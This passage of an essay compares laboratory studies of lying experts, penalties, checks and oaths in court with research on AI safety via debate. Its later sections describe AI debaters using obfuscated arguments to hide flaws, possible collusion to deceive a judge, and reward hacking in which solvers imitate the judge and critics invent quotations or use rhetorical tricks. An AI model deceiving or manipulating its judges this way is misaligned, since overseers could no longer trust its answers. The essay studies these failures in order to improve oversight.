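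Game theory predicts that jurors will learn nothing from these experts. Suppose jurors trusted any answer that both experts gave. The hostile expert would expect the friendly one to tell the truth, and would always give the other answer. Jurors would then always hear one "a" and one "b", and could do no better than ignore both. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because lying carries no penalty for the speaker. Other economists have argued that competition between opposed parties reveals the truth, though in the best-known model of this kind, by Milgrom and Roberts, parties can hide facts but cannot invent them.

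Boudreau (2007) reported an early set of these experiments, with 144 students, in the dissertation *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart?* The friendly expert told the truth in 10 of 12 trials and the hostile one in 3 of 12. Jurors earned 19 cents a problem and students who worked alone earned 13 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Boudreau concluded that competition alone doesn't help jurors.

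In a study with more students, Boudreau and McCubbins concluded that competition between experts helps jurors, but their evidence is weak. Competition raised a juror's chance of answering correctly by an estimated 14 percentage points, but the margin of error just includes zero, and jurors didn't reliably earn more. The clear gain came when both experts gave the right answer, which made jurors 37 percentage points more likely to choose it. The two experts agreed on a wrong answer only twice, so jurors who trusted agreement were nearly always right.

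This would seldom help a court. The experts agreed on the truth only when the hostile expert passed up a chance to profit, and opposing sides who agree about a fact rarely need a trial to establish it. Keane and the mechanic, for example, contradict each other.

### Adding penalties and checks

In other versions, an expert paid $1, $5 or $15 for every false statement. In still others, the experimenter checked the statements and replaced any false one with the right answer before the jurors heard it. The experimenter did this either every time or half the time, depending on the roll of a die, and sometimes also fined experts caught lying.

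The next table shows the estimated changes in percentage points. It compares the experts' honesty with their honesty under competition alone, and the jurors' answers with those of students who heard no experts. "Uncertain" means the margin of error includes zero.

| Version | Change in chance that an expert tells the truth | Change in chance that a juror answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | – | +14 (uncertain) |
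| $1 penalty | +41 | +51 |
| $5 penalty | +45 | +50 |
| $15 penalty | +44 | +56 |
| Check half the time, no fine | +5 (uncertain) | +23 |
| Check half the time, $1 fine if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Check every time, no fine | +22 (uncertain) | +54 |
| Check every time, $1 fine if caught | +46 | +58 |
| Experts exchange reasons, no penalty or check | −11 (uncertain) | +44 |

Checks without fines did little to make experts more honest, because an expert whose lie the experimenter corrected ended up no worse off than one who had told the truth. Jurors still benefited from the corrections. Adding a $1 fine made experts much more honest, even when the experimenter checked only half the time.

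The size of the penalty made no measurable difference to the experts' honesty, but the estimates are too imprecise to be strong evidence that size doesn't matter. The true effect of the $1 penalty could be anywhere from 15 to 67 points, and that of the $15 penalty from 18 to 70.

### When the experts argue

The experiment in the last row of the table is the closest to a real trial. Each expert could give up to three reasons for an answer and respond to the other expert's reasons, and the jurors then read a transcript. The friendly expert always told the truth and the hostile one always lied, yet jurors did much better than with bare answers. A juror who couldn't solve a problem in a minute might still notice a mistake in someone else's solution.

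Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, used the same experiments to ask which jurors benefited and on which problems. They divided the jurors at the median SAT math score, and called a problem hard if fewer than half of the students working alone had solved it. These are their estimates of what jurors earned per problem, in cents:

| Version | Lower-scoring jurors | Higher-scoring jurors | Hard problems | Easy problems |
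|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 2 | 29 |
| Competition alone | 7 | 19 | 13 | 25 |
| Experts exchange reasons | 27 | 34 | 12 | 45 |
| Check half the time, no fine | 32 | 29 | −9 | 50 |
| $1 penalty | 28 | 32 | 36 | 44 |
| $15 penalty | 35 | 36 | 40 | 53 |

(One figure exceeds the 50-cent maximum because these are estimates from a statistical model.)

Competition alone did not help the lower-scoring jurors, who earned 7 cents with two experts and 9 cents with none. A $15 penalty closed the gap between them and the other jurors. Boudreau and McCubbins report that exchanging reasons also closed the gap, but this is less convincing. When experts had to pay $1 for each reason, the gap was 11 cents, compared with 12 cents under competition alone, and it counted as closed only because the estimate was less precise.

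Hearing reasons helped jurors on easy problems, but on hard ones they earned 12 cents, about the same as when they heard only answers. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the arguments were too difficult to follow or turned into accusations of lying. When the experimenter checked half the time and fined nobody, jurors lost 9 cents per hard problem, perhaps because they trusted lies that had gone unchecked.

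Boudreau (2007), in *Jurors are competent cue-takers*, argued from similar experiments that courts don't need specially qualified jurors, because penalties and checks can make up for what ordinary jurors don't know. That holds only if they work as well in court as in the laboratory. In one of these experiments, jurors answered only 83% of the problems correctly even when a check guaranteed that every statement was true.

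### When the decisive fact never comes out

*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) used laboratory disputes, some under adversarial and some under court-led procedure, to study cases where neither partisan lawyers nor a questioning judge can uncover the truth. The economist Hyun Song Shin had predicted that decision makers would respond to a missing fact in systematically different ways under the two procedures, but the participants didn't reason as Shin had supposed. Those in the adversarial version were more inclined to split the disputed money equally.

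This is a problem for many models of trials, which rely on a court that draws careful conclusions from silence or missing evidence. If jurors who couldn't decide about the crack split the $50,000, Keane's lie would save him $25,000 without convincing anyone. He would still lose the other $25,000, but so would an honest dealer. Posner measured deterrence by how much more a guilty party can expect to lose than an innocent one, and here that difference is zero.

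Experiments of this kind begin with an existing dispute, so they can't show whether one procedure leads more people to settle, or to behave honestly in the first place.

### Size against probability

The models of perjury usually treat making a sanction harsher and making it more likely as interchangeable. Boudreau varied both in experiments in which a single speaker knew the answer and profited when listeners got it wrong. Students working alone earned 13 cents a problem. Listeners earned 39 cents when the speaker faced a $15 penalty for lying, almost as much as the 42 cents they earned when the speaker shared their interests. They earned 10 cents with a $5 penalty and 17 cents with a $1 penalty.

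The speaker's payoffs explain most of this. If 11 listeners believe everything, a lie turns a loss of $5.50 into a gain of $5.50, so it is worth $11. Of the three penalties, only the $15 one exceeds that. To deter lying, a penalty that is certain to be imposed therefore has to be larger than the gain from the lie. Below that level, a fivefold increase had no measurable effect.

A $1 penalty worked much better on competing experts, probably in part because a lie is worth less when someone else contradicts it, but that can't fully explain the result. By the 2009 estimates, jurors earned about 13 cents each under competition alone, so a hostile expert facing 11 of them lost about $1.43 a problem. With the $1 penalty, jurors earned about 30 cents each and the hostile expert lost about $3.30. An expert who kept lying might have lost only $2.43, the original $1.43 plus the penalty. Hostile experts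 therefore seem to have been more honest than was in their financial interest, perhaps because they took the announcement of a penalty to mean that lying was wrong.

Boudreau also varied the chance that the single speaker would be checked, and the speaker paid a $2 fine for each lie caught. The last column of the next table shows what listeners would have earned by believing every statement, even if the speaker had always lied.

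| Chance of a check | Average earnings | Earnings from believing a constant liar |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 cents | −20 cents |
| 50% | 23 cents | 0 |
| 70% | 16 cents | 20 cents |
| 90% | 25 cents | 40 cents |
| 100% | 39 cents | 50 cents |

At 70% and above, listeners would have earned more by believing everything. Their low earnings therefore reflect their distrust, and may be a poor measure of how often the speaker lied. Earnings also did not rise steadily with the chance of a check or the size of the penalty, and some groups were small. These experiments can't establish whether the size of the penalty or the chance of a check matters more to a liar.

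The reasoning used for Keane also shows how a larger fine could make up for less frequent checks. With 11 trusting listeners and a $2 fine, lying is profitable on average when the chance of a check is below about 85%. To remove that profit, the fine would have to be $11 at a 50% chance of a check and $1,089 at a 1% chance.

Boudreau did not test that last kind of sanction. One version combined a $15 penalty with a 30% chance of a check, but speakers appear to have owed the $15 for every lie, whether or not the check caught it. Listeners earned 38 cents, about the same as with the penalty alone. Weaker deterrents worked better together than alone. Listeners earned 26 cents with a $1 penalty and a 30% chance of a check, compared with 17 cents with the penalty alone and 8 cents with the check alone.

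### Promises without punishment

If an announced penalty works partly by reminding people not to lie, a promise might do the same without a penalty. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, using an online game in which players could keep more money by underreporting income for tax. Ten of the oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points compared with no oath.

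The other 11 oaths had no clear effect, so the wording matters. Zickfeld and colleagues found that neither experts nor laypeople could predict which oaths would work best, although the experts came closer.

A smaller project, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, combined several studies and found that an oath reduced the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth. If 200 of 1,000 witnesses would lie without an oath, that reduction would leave about 166 liars. In one of the studies, the oath made people less honest, and some earlier research, especially outside the laboratory, had found no benefit.

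Oaths may also work better against some lies than others. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, 33% of management students told a lie that helped them at a partner's expense, and an oath cut such lies by 70%. When a lie benefited both people, 79% told it, and the oath had no significant effect. A yard hand who lies to protect Keane may likewise feel he is doing someone a favor. But his lie would cost Hart $50,000, and the oath might matter more when a lie hurts someone.

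American witnesses swear or affirm that they will tell the truth, so the current rate of lying already reflects any effect of the oath. Courts could get more from the oath only by finding better wording, and they would have to test it, since even experts are bad at guessing which wording will work.

### How far this reaches into court

The experimenter already knew the right answer, so an expert who lied was certain to pay the $15 penalty. Perjury charges come months or years later, if at all, and for most witnesses the chance of being charged is probably below 2%. The laboratory results therefore support sanctions that usually follow a lie, as truth bonds might, but they are poor evidence that the existing threat of prosecution keeps witnesses honest.

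The checks are even less realistic. Boudreau and McCubbins describe cross-examination as a form of verification, but their experimenter corrected lies without error and never accused an honest expert. Hart's lawyer can give the jury reasons to doubt Keane's denial, but she can't replace it with the truth. Saykaly's mock trial showed that such questioning can also make people doubt honest witnesses.

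Other differences suggest that real witnesses may lie less than the students did. The students broke no law by lying, took no oath, and cost a deceived juror only 50 cents. If real witnesses overestimate the risk of prison, perjury law could also deter more lies than the average sanction suggests.

### An experiment with rare sanctions

Researchers could test how the likelihood and timing of a penalty affect lying while keeping the average penalty at $1 per liar. Each witness would know a fact and would gain $5 if a juror believed a lie about it. Each would also have a $100 account from which the researchers could deduct penalties. In one group every liar would lose $1, in a second one liar in ten would lose $10, and in a third one in a hundred would lose $100. Half of each group would learn the outcome and receive their balance the same day, and the other half six months later.

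If all three groups lied equally often, long sentences could make up for rare prosecutions. If the third group lied more, that would mean the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and courts would gain little by raising the maximum sentence for perjury. If it lied less, that would suggest people give too much weight to small chances of a large loss, which would help the present system deter lying.

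The study would also need a group with no sanction, to show how much each sanction helped, and a group told only that liars might lose money. The second group would resemble real witnesses, who aren't told the odds of being punished. With three sanctions, each tested at two timings, the study would have eight groups in all. Detecting a drop in lying from 50% to 40% would take about 390 witnesses per group, and their accounts would hold about $312,000 in total.

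Experiments of this kind cannot threaten anyone with prison. To test the effect of that threat, courts could have judges remind a random half of witnesses, just before they testify, that perjury carries up to five years in prison. Researchers could then compare both groups' testimony with recordings of the disputed events. If 5% of witnesses normally lie, researchers would need about 6,700 witnesses in each group to detect a fall to 4%.

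## What the courtroom evidence implies for AI debate

Boudreau and McCubbins's jurors solved more math problems after reading an argument between two opposed experts. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar contest for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to check directly. Two AI debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge who knows less than they do picks a winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. After training, users can ask for an answer without running a debate.

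The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said only evidence could show whether this is true in a particular setting. A lie here means a false statement that helps a debater win, so nobody has to decide what an AI system believes.

### Narrowing a dispute

Irving and colleagues used the example of counting primes to show how a debate could settle a question too large for the judge. Suppose one debater says there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. It must also say how many are in each half of the range. At least one of those counts is wrong, so its opponent points to a half with a wrong count. The debater then has to split that half in two and give a count for each part. After about 20 rounds, the two sides disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

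"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment in which a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating agents chose the pixels. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't change them, just as the parties in Fluet and Lanzi's model can hide evidence but can't forge it. Most arguments, by contrast, contain statements that a debater can invent.

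### Questioning a saved copy

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described tests of debate in which people played the debaters. One problem was ambiguity. Suppose a debater has to defend the false answer that a boat's engine has no crack. The debater says that the engine passed inspection, and that an engine that passes inspection has no crack. If the opponent disputes the first statement, the debater can say that "inspection" meant a routine check of the oil and belts, which the engine did pass. If the opponent disputes the second, the debater can say that "inspection" meant a pressure test, which would have revealed a crack but never took place.

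Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by adding a form of cross-examination. The system saves a copy of the debater each time the debater makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is in dispute, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If the answers conflict, the opponent can quote them to the judge. Courts achieve something similar by taking depositions before trial and by sending witnesses out of the room while others testify.

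### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano found another problem that they couldn't fix. The debate about primes works only if the opponent knows which half contains the mistake. Their example was RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two secret primes. A dishonest debater could pick a number X and say that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Its opponent can prove that RSA-2048 isn't prime, so it knows that at least one of these statements is false, but it can't show which without finding the factors, and neither debater can do that. The dishonest debater can also say that its opponent's proof must contain a mistake somewhere too.

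They called such cases obfuscated arguments. They doubted that this one would fool a judge, but they could construct less obvious ones for every physics question they studied. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random will find it only 2% of the time. The judge can't reject every long argument either, because some true answers need one. If an honest argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 37%.

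Obfuscated arguments weaken Sanchirico's argument that detail makes a lie easier to expose. Hart's lawyer could check the details of Keane's trip to Portland against records, but the extra steps in an obfuscated argument make the lie harder to expose, because the opponent can't tell which step to attack.

### Who has to find the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by making the side that presents an argument find the mistake. One debater, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

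In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give each of the two statements a 50% chance. The prover would have to show that one of those estimates was wrong, which it can't do without the factors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against false arguments while using about as much computing power as the prover. A 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem.

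The drawback is that some true arguments lose too. The prover needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates, and may not be able to find one for some true claims. A burden of proof similarly makes honest people lose when they can't prove their case.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler method for the same kind of problem. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 research papers support it, and a debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the debater is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false statement, and ten random picks would find at least one about 94% of the time.

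If the debater says that only 50 papers support the claim, one mistake could reverse the conclusion, and checking one paper at random might have only a 2% chance of finding it. The rules therefore let the opponent win by showing that the argument is this fragile. When whether each paper supports the claim is a complicated question, the debate has to go through further levels. If the chance of finding the flaw is one in four at each of three levels, a single run would expose a lie one time in 64, and a 95% chance of exposing it would take about 190 runs.

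Li and colleagues proved that honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and that this holds for each question, not just on average. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concludes that a human judge needs to inspect very little of a debate transcript to decide correctly.

The proofs by Brown-Cohen and Li and their colleagues assume that the human judge answers the final, simple questions correctly. The courtroom experiments give reason to doubt that assumption when the judge must decide whom to believe. The assumption is much safer when the judge only has to check whether a number is prime.

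A proof that honesty wins also doesn't guarantee that training will produce honest debaters. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator to debate questions about long texts. The debaters learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative exchanges. Guan and Hou blamed a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the training method. But their models had only one billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have, so more capable models might do better.

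### How debaters differ from witnesses

Sanchirico's explanation of why lying is hard depends on the limits of human memory. An AI debater can reread the whole transcript before each answer and check for conflicts with its earlier answers. Fatigue and a long series of questions should therefore be less likely to expose it than to expose Keane.

The opponent can make up for some of this by questioning separate copies of the debater, which is much easier than finding a second witness to Keane's trip. If 50 copies give different answers about who paid for lunch, the debater is probably making up the answer. But agreement between copies is weaker evidence than agreement between the two brothers, because copies of the same model may invent the same answer without planning it if they all rate that answer as most likely.

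Answers can also be consistent but false. In *LM vs LM* (2023), one language model questioned another about a factual claim, usually asking six or seven questions. Some false claims went undetected, perhaps because the second model had learned a set of false facts that fit together. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a system that writes yes-or-no questions whose answers should follow from a model's earlier explanation, then compares the actual answers with the expected ones. This method can reveal contradictions, but it would not detect a false story that is coherent.

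A debater's opponent may know more than a lawyer does. Hart's lawyer might never learn that the mechanic sent an invoice, whereas two debaters built from the same model start with much the same knowledge. But Keane and Hart already have opposing interests when they come to court, while debaters oppose each other only because developers reward them for it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

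Punishment differs even more. A prosecutor has to prove that Keane knew his statement was false, while a developer can penalize every false statement that a check detects, as Cooter and Emons wanted courts to do. In their original proposal, Irving and colleagues told judges to vote against any debater caught lying. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) relaxed that rule, partly because judges can't always tell whether a debater has lied. Developers therefore still face Sanchirico's objection that having a penalty doesn't help identify who deserves it.

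### The price of a false claim

Suppose a lie gains a debater 1 unit of reward, and developers check 2% of its claims at random. The check catches 90% of false claims and wrongly faults 5% of true ones. If the penalty is *P*, a false claim costs 0.02 × 0.90 × *P*, or 0.018*P*, on average. A true claim costs 0.02 × 0.05 × *P*, or 0.001*P*. Lying stops being profitable when

0.018*P* − 0.001*P* ≥ 1

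The penalty must therefore be about 59 units, and an honest debater loses about 0.06 units per claim. Out of 1,000 true claims, developers would check about 20 and wrongly penalize one. Out of 1,000 false claims, they would penalize 18, and the debater would lose about 1,059 units, more than the 1,000 it gained.

The next table shows what happens when the check is less accurate, again with 2% of claims checked.

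| Check | False claims caught | True claims wrongly faulted | Penalty needed | Average cost of a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 5% | 59 | 0.06 |
| Invented test that Keane faced | 60% | 20% | 125 | 0.5 |
| People watching a speaker, from Bond and DePaulo | 47% | 39% | 625 | 4.9 |

With a check as weak as the last one, an honest debater would lose almost five units per claim and a lie would gain only one, so the best strategy would be to say as little as possible.

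Checking more often wouldn't reduce the average loss to honest debaters, which depends only on how well the check separates true claims from false ones. If developers checked 10% of claims instead of 2%, the penalty in the first row would fall from 59 to 12, but debaters would still lose an average of 0.06 units per true claim. More frequent checks would make the losses less erratic, which might make it easier for a model to learn from them.

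Developers could give debaters 0.06 units for every claim to offset mistaken penalties. Honesty and lying would remain equally attractive, but debaters could gain by adding trivial true statements, so the rules would have to limit how many they could make.

The checks must also be unpredictable and cover every kind of claim. If developers can check arithmetic but not predictions about the next decade, a debater could learn to be honest about arithmetic and lie about predictions. Even if developers checked 2% of claims on average, they would check none of the predictions, so no penalty would be large enough to deter lies about them.

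### The case that debate improves on courts

Unlike courts, developers can run thousands of debates on questions with known answers, measure the judge's mistakes and change the rules. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this with math problems. RLAIF is training in which an AI judge supplies the reward, and reward hacking means exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

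When a weaker model judged solutions without a critic, the model that wrote the solutions learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments that imitated the judge or a critic. The judge became less accurate, and eventually the solutions did too. Adding a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution kept the judge accurate for much longer.

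The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, but accuracy with the critic also held up as training continued. This stability matters more for questions without known answers, because developers wouldn't know when to stop training.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In three pairs, adding a critic cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. A good test of testimony should likewise help people reject more false testimony without rejecting more true testimony, which questioning failed to do in Saykaly's mock trial.

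People can benefit too, though the evidence is weaker. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 human judges. The judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, read an AI debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI system instead argued for one answer and took questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

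The rise of 16 points makes debate look more useful than it was. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject, so accuracy began below 50%. Random guessing would have raised it to 50% without any debate. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, in which case the margin of error around the final 57.6% would include 50%. When the second question was about a related topic instead, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this too could easily be due to chance.

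A debate could also let the judge question both sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges could question either debater during three rounds. A judge who suspects that one side is hiding something can ask the other side, which partly answers Frankel's objection to questioning by ill-informed judges.

### The case that debate inherits their faults

Like the lawyers' techniques that Frankel criticized, rhetorical tricks can help either side of an AI debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an emphasis on whatever came first. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them,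 whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

The margin of error ranges from 3 to 14 points, and the study was too small to show which tricks worked. Liu and colleagues also kept only debates in which a trick had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and hadn't backfired with any of the others. This filtering makes the effect larger than careless writing would produce, but training also selects for whatever sways the judge.

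Liu and colleagues left the other side's statements unchanged when they added the tricks, so that side had no chance to respond. A real opponent could point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. It could also use tricks of its own, which might cancel out the first side's or confuse the judge. The results show that judges are vulnerable to rhetoric, but not how much of the effect would remain in a real debate.

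Kenton and colleagues found that a critic with no word limit learned to write longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. A limit of up to 150 words kept the contest balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. When they weakened the judge, the critic often bluffed by inventing quotations or falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed.

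Instructions to be honest didn't stop critics from attacking and quibbling. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to argue against every solution, but both groups learned to do this because they were trained on the same reward. Solvers initially told to give wrong answers also stopped following their instructions and learned to give right ones, because that was an easier way to win.

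The training did include a penalty for exceeding the word limit. A program can count words without error, and the penalty doesn't depend on why a critic wrote too many. Invented quotations would be almost as easy to penalize, because a program can search the solution for the quoted words. That search would not catch an accurate but misleading quotation, just as the perjury statute did not cover Bronston's answer.

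A debate can also make judges less careful. Elasky and colleagues found two pairs of models that debate didn't help. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers. Once the critic had spoken, the judge checked the solution much less often and summarized the disagreement as if it were testimony instead of testing the claims. Jurors listening to Keane and the mechanic often have to rely on testimony because they can't inspect the engine themselves, but an AI judge has less reason to do so when it can run the disputed program.

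Carro and colleagues also found that debate didn't reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. A developer who tested only GPT-5.2 might wrongly conclude that debate would help Claude Sonnet 4.

The result may also depend on which side argues better, as it does in court. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), most of the wrong verdicts people gave after a debate resulted from mistakes by the debater defending the right answer, especially poorly chosen quotations. More capable debaters might make fewer such mistakes, but their opponents would improve as well.

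### When a reply helps

Letting the first debater answer its critic gives a debate a version of redirect, which helped in Fluet and Lanzi's model. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether these replies help. When Elasky and colleagues removed them, they saw no measurable change in the judges' accuracy. A single criticism provided almost all the benefit and used fewer resources.

Kenton and colleagues also found that a reply made no difference with their ordinary judge but helped when they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With a reply, the weakened judge stayed more accurate during training, and the solver did nearly as well as it had with the ordinary judge and no reply. The replies were often full of capital letters and accusations against the critic, but the judge focused more on the mathematics after reading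 them.

These results are consistent if a reply matters mainly when the judge can't check a criticism without help. Elasky and colleagues' judges and Kenton and colleagues' ordinary judge could see the whole problem and test the proposed answer. Fluet and Lanzi's judge couldn't see what a plaintiff was hiding, so a misleading question did more harm. Irving and colleagues designed debate for questions the judge can't answer without help, so developers shouldn't drop the reply just because it adds nothing on easier ones.
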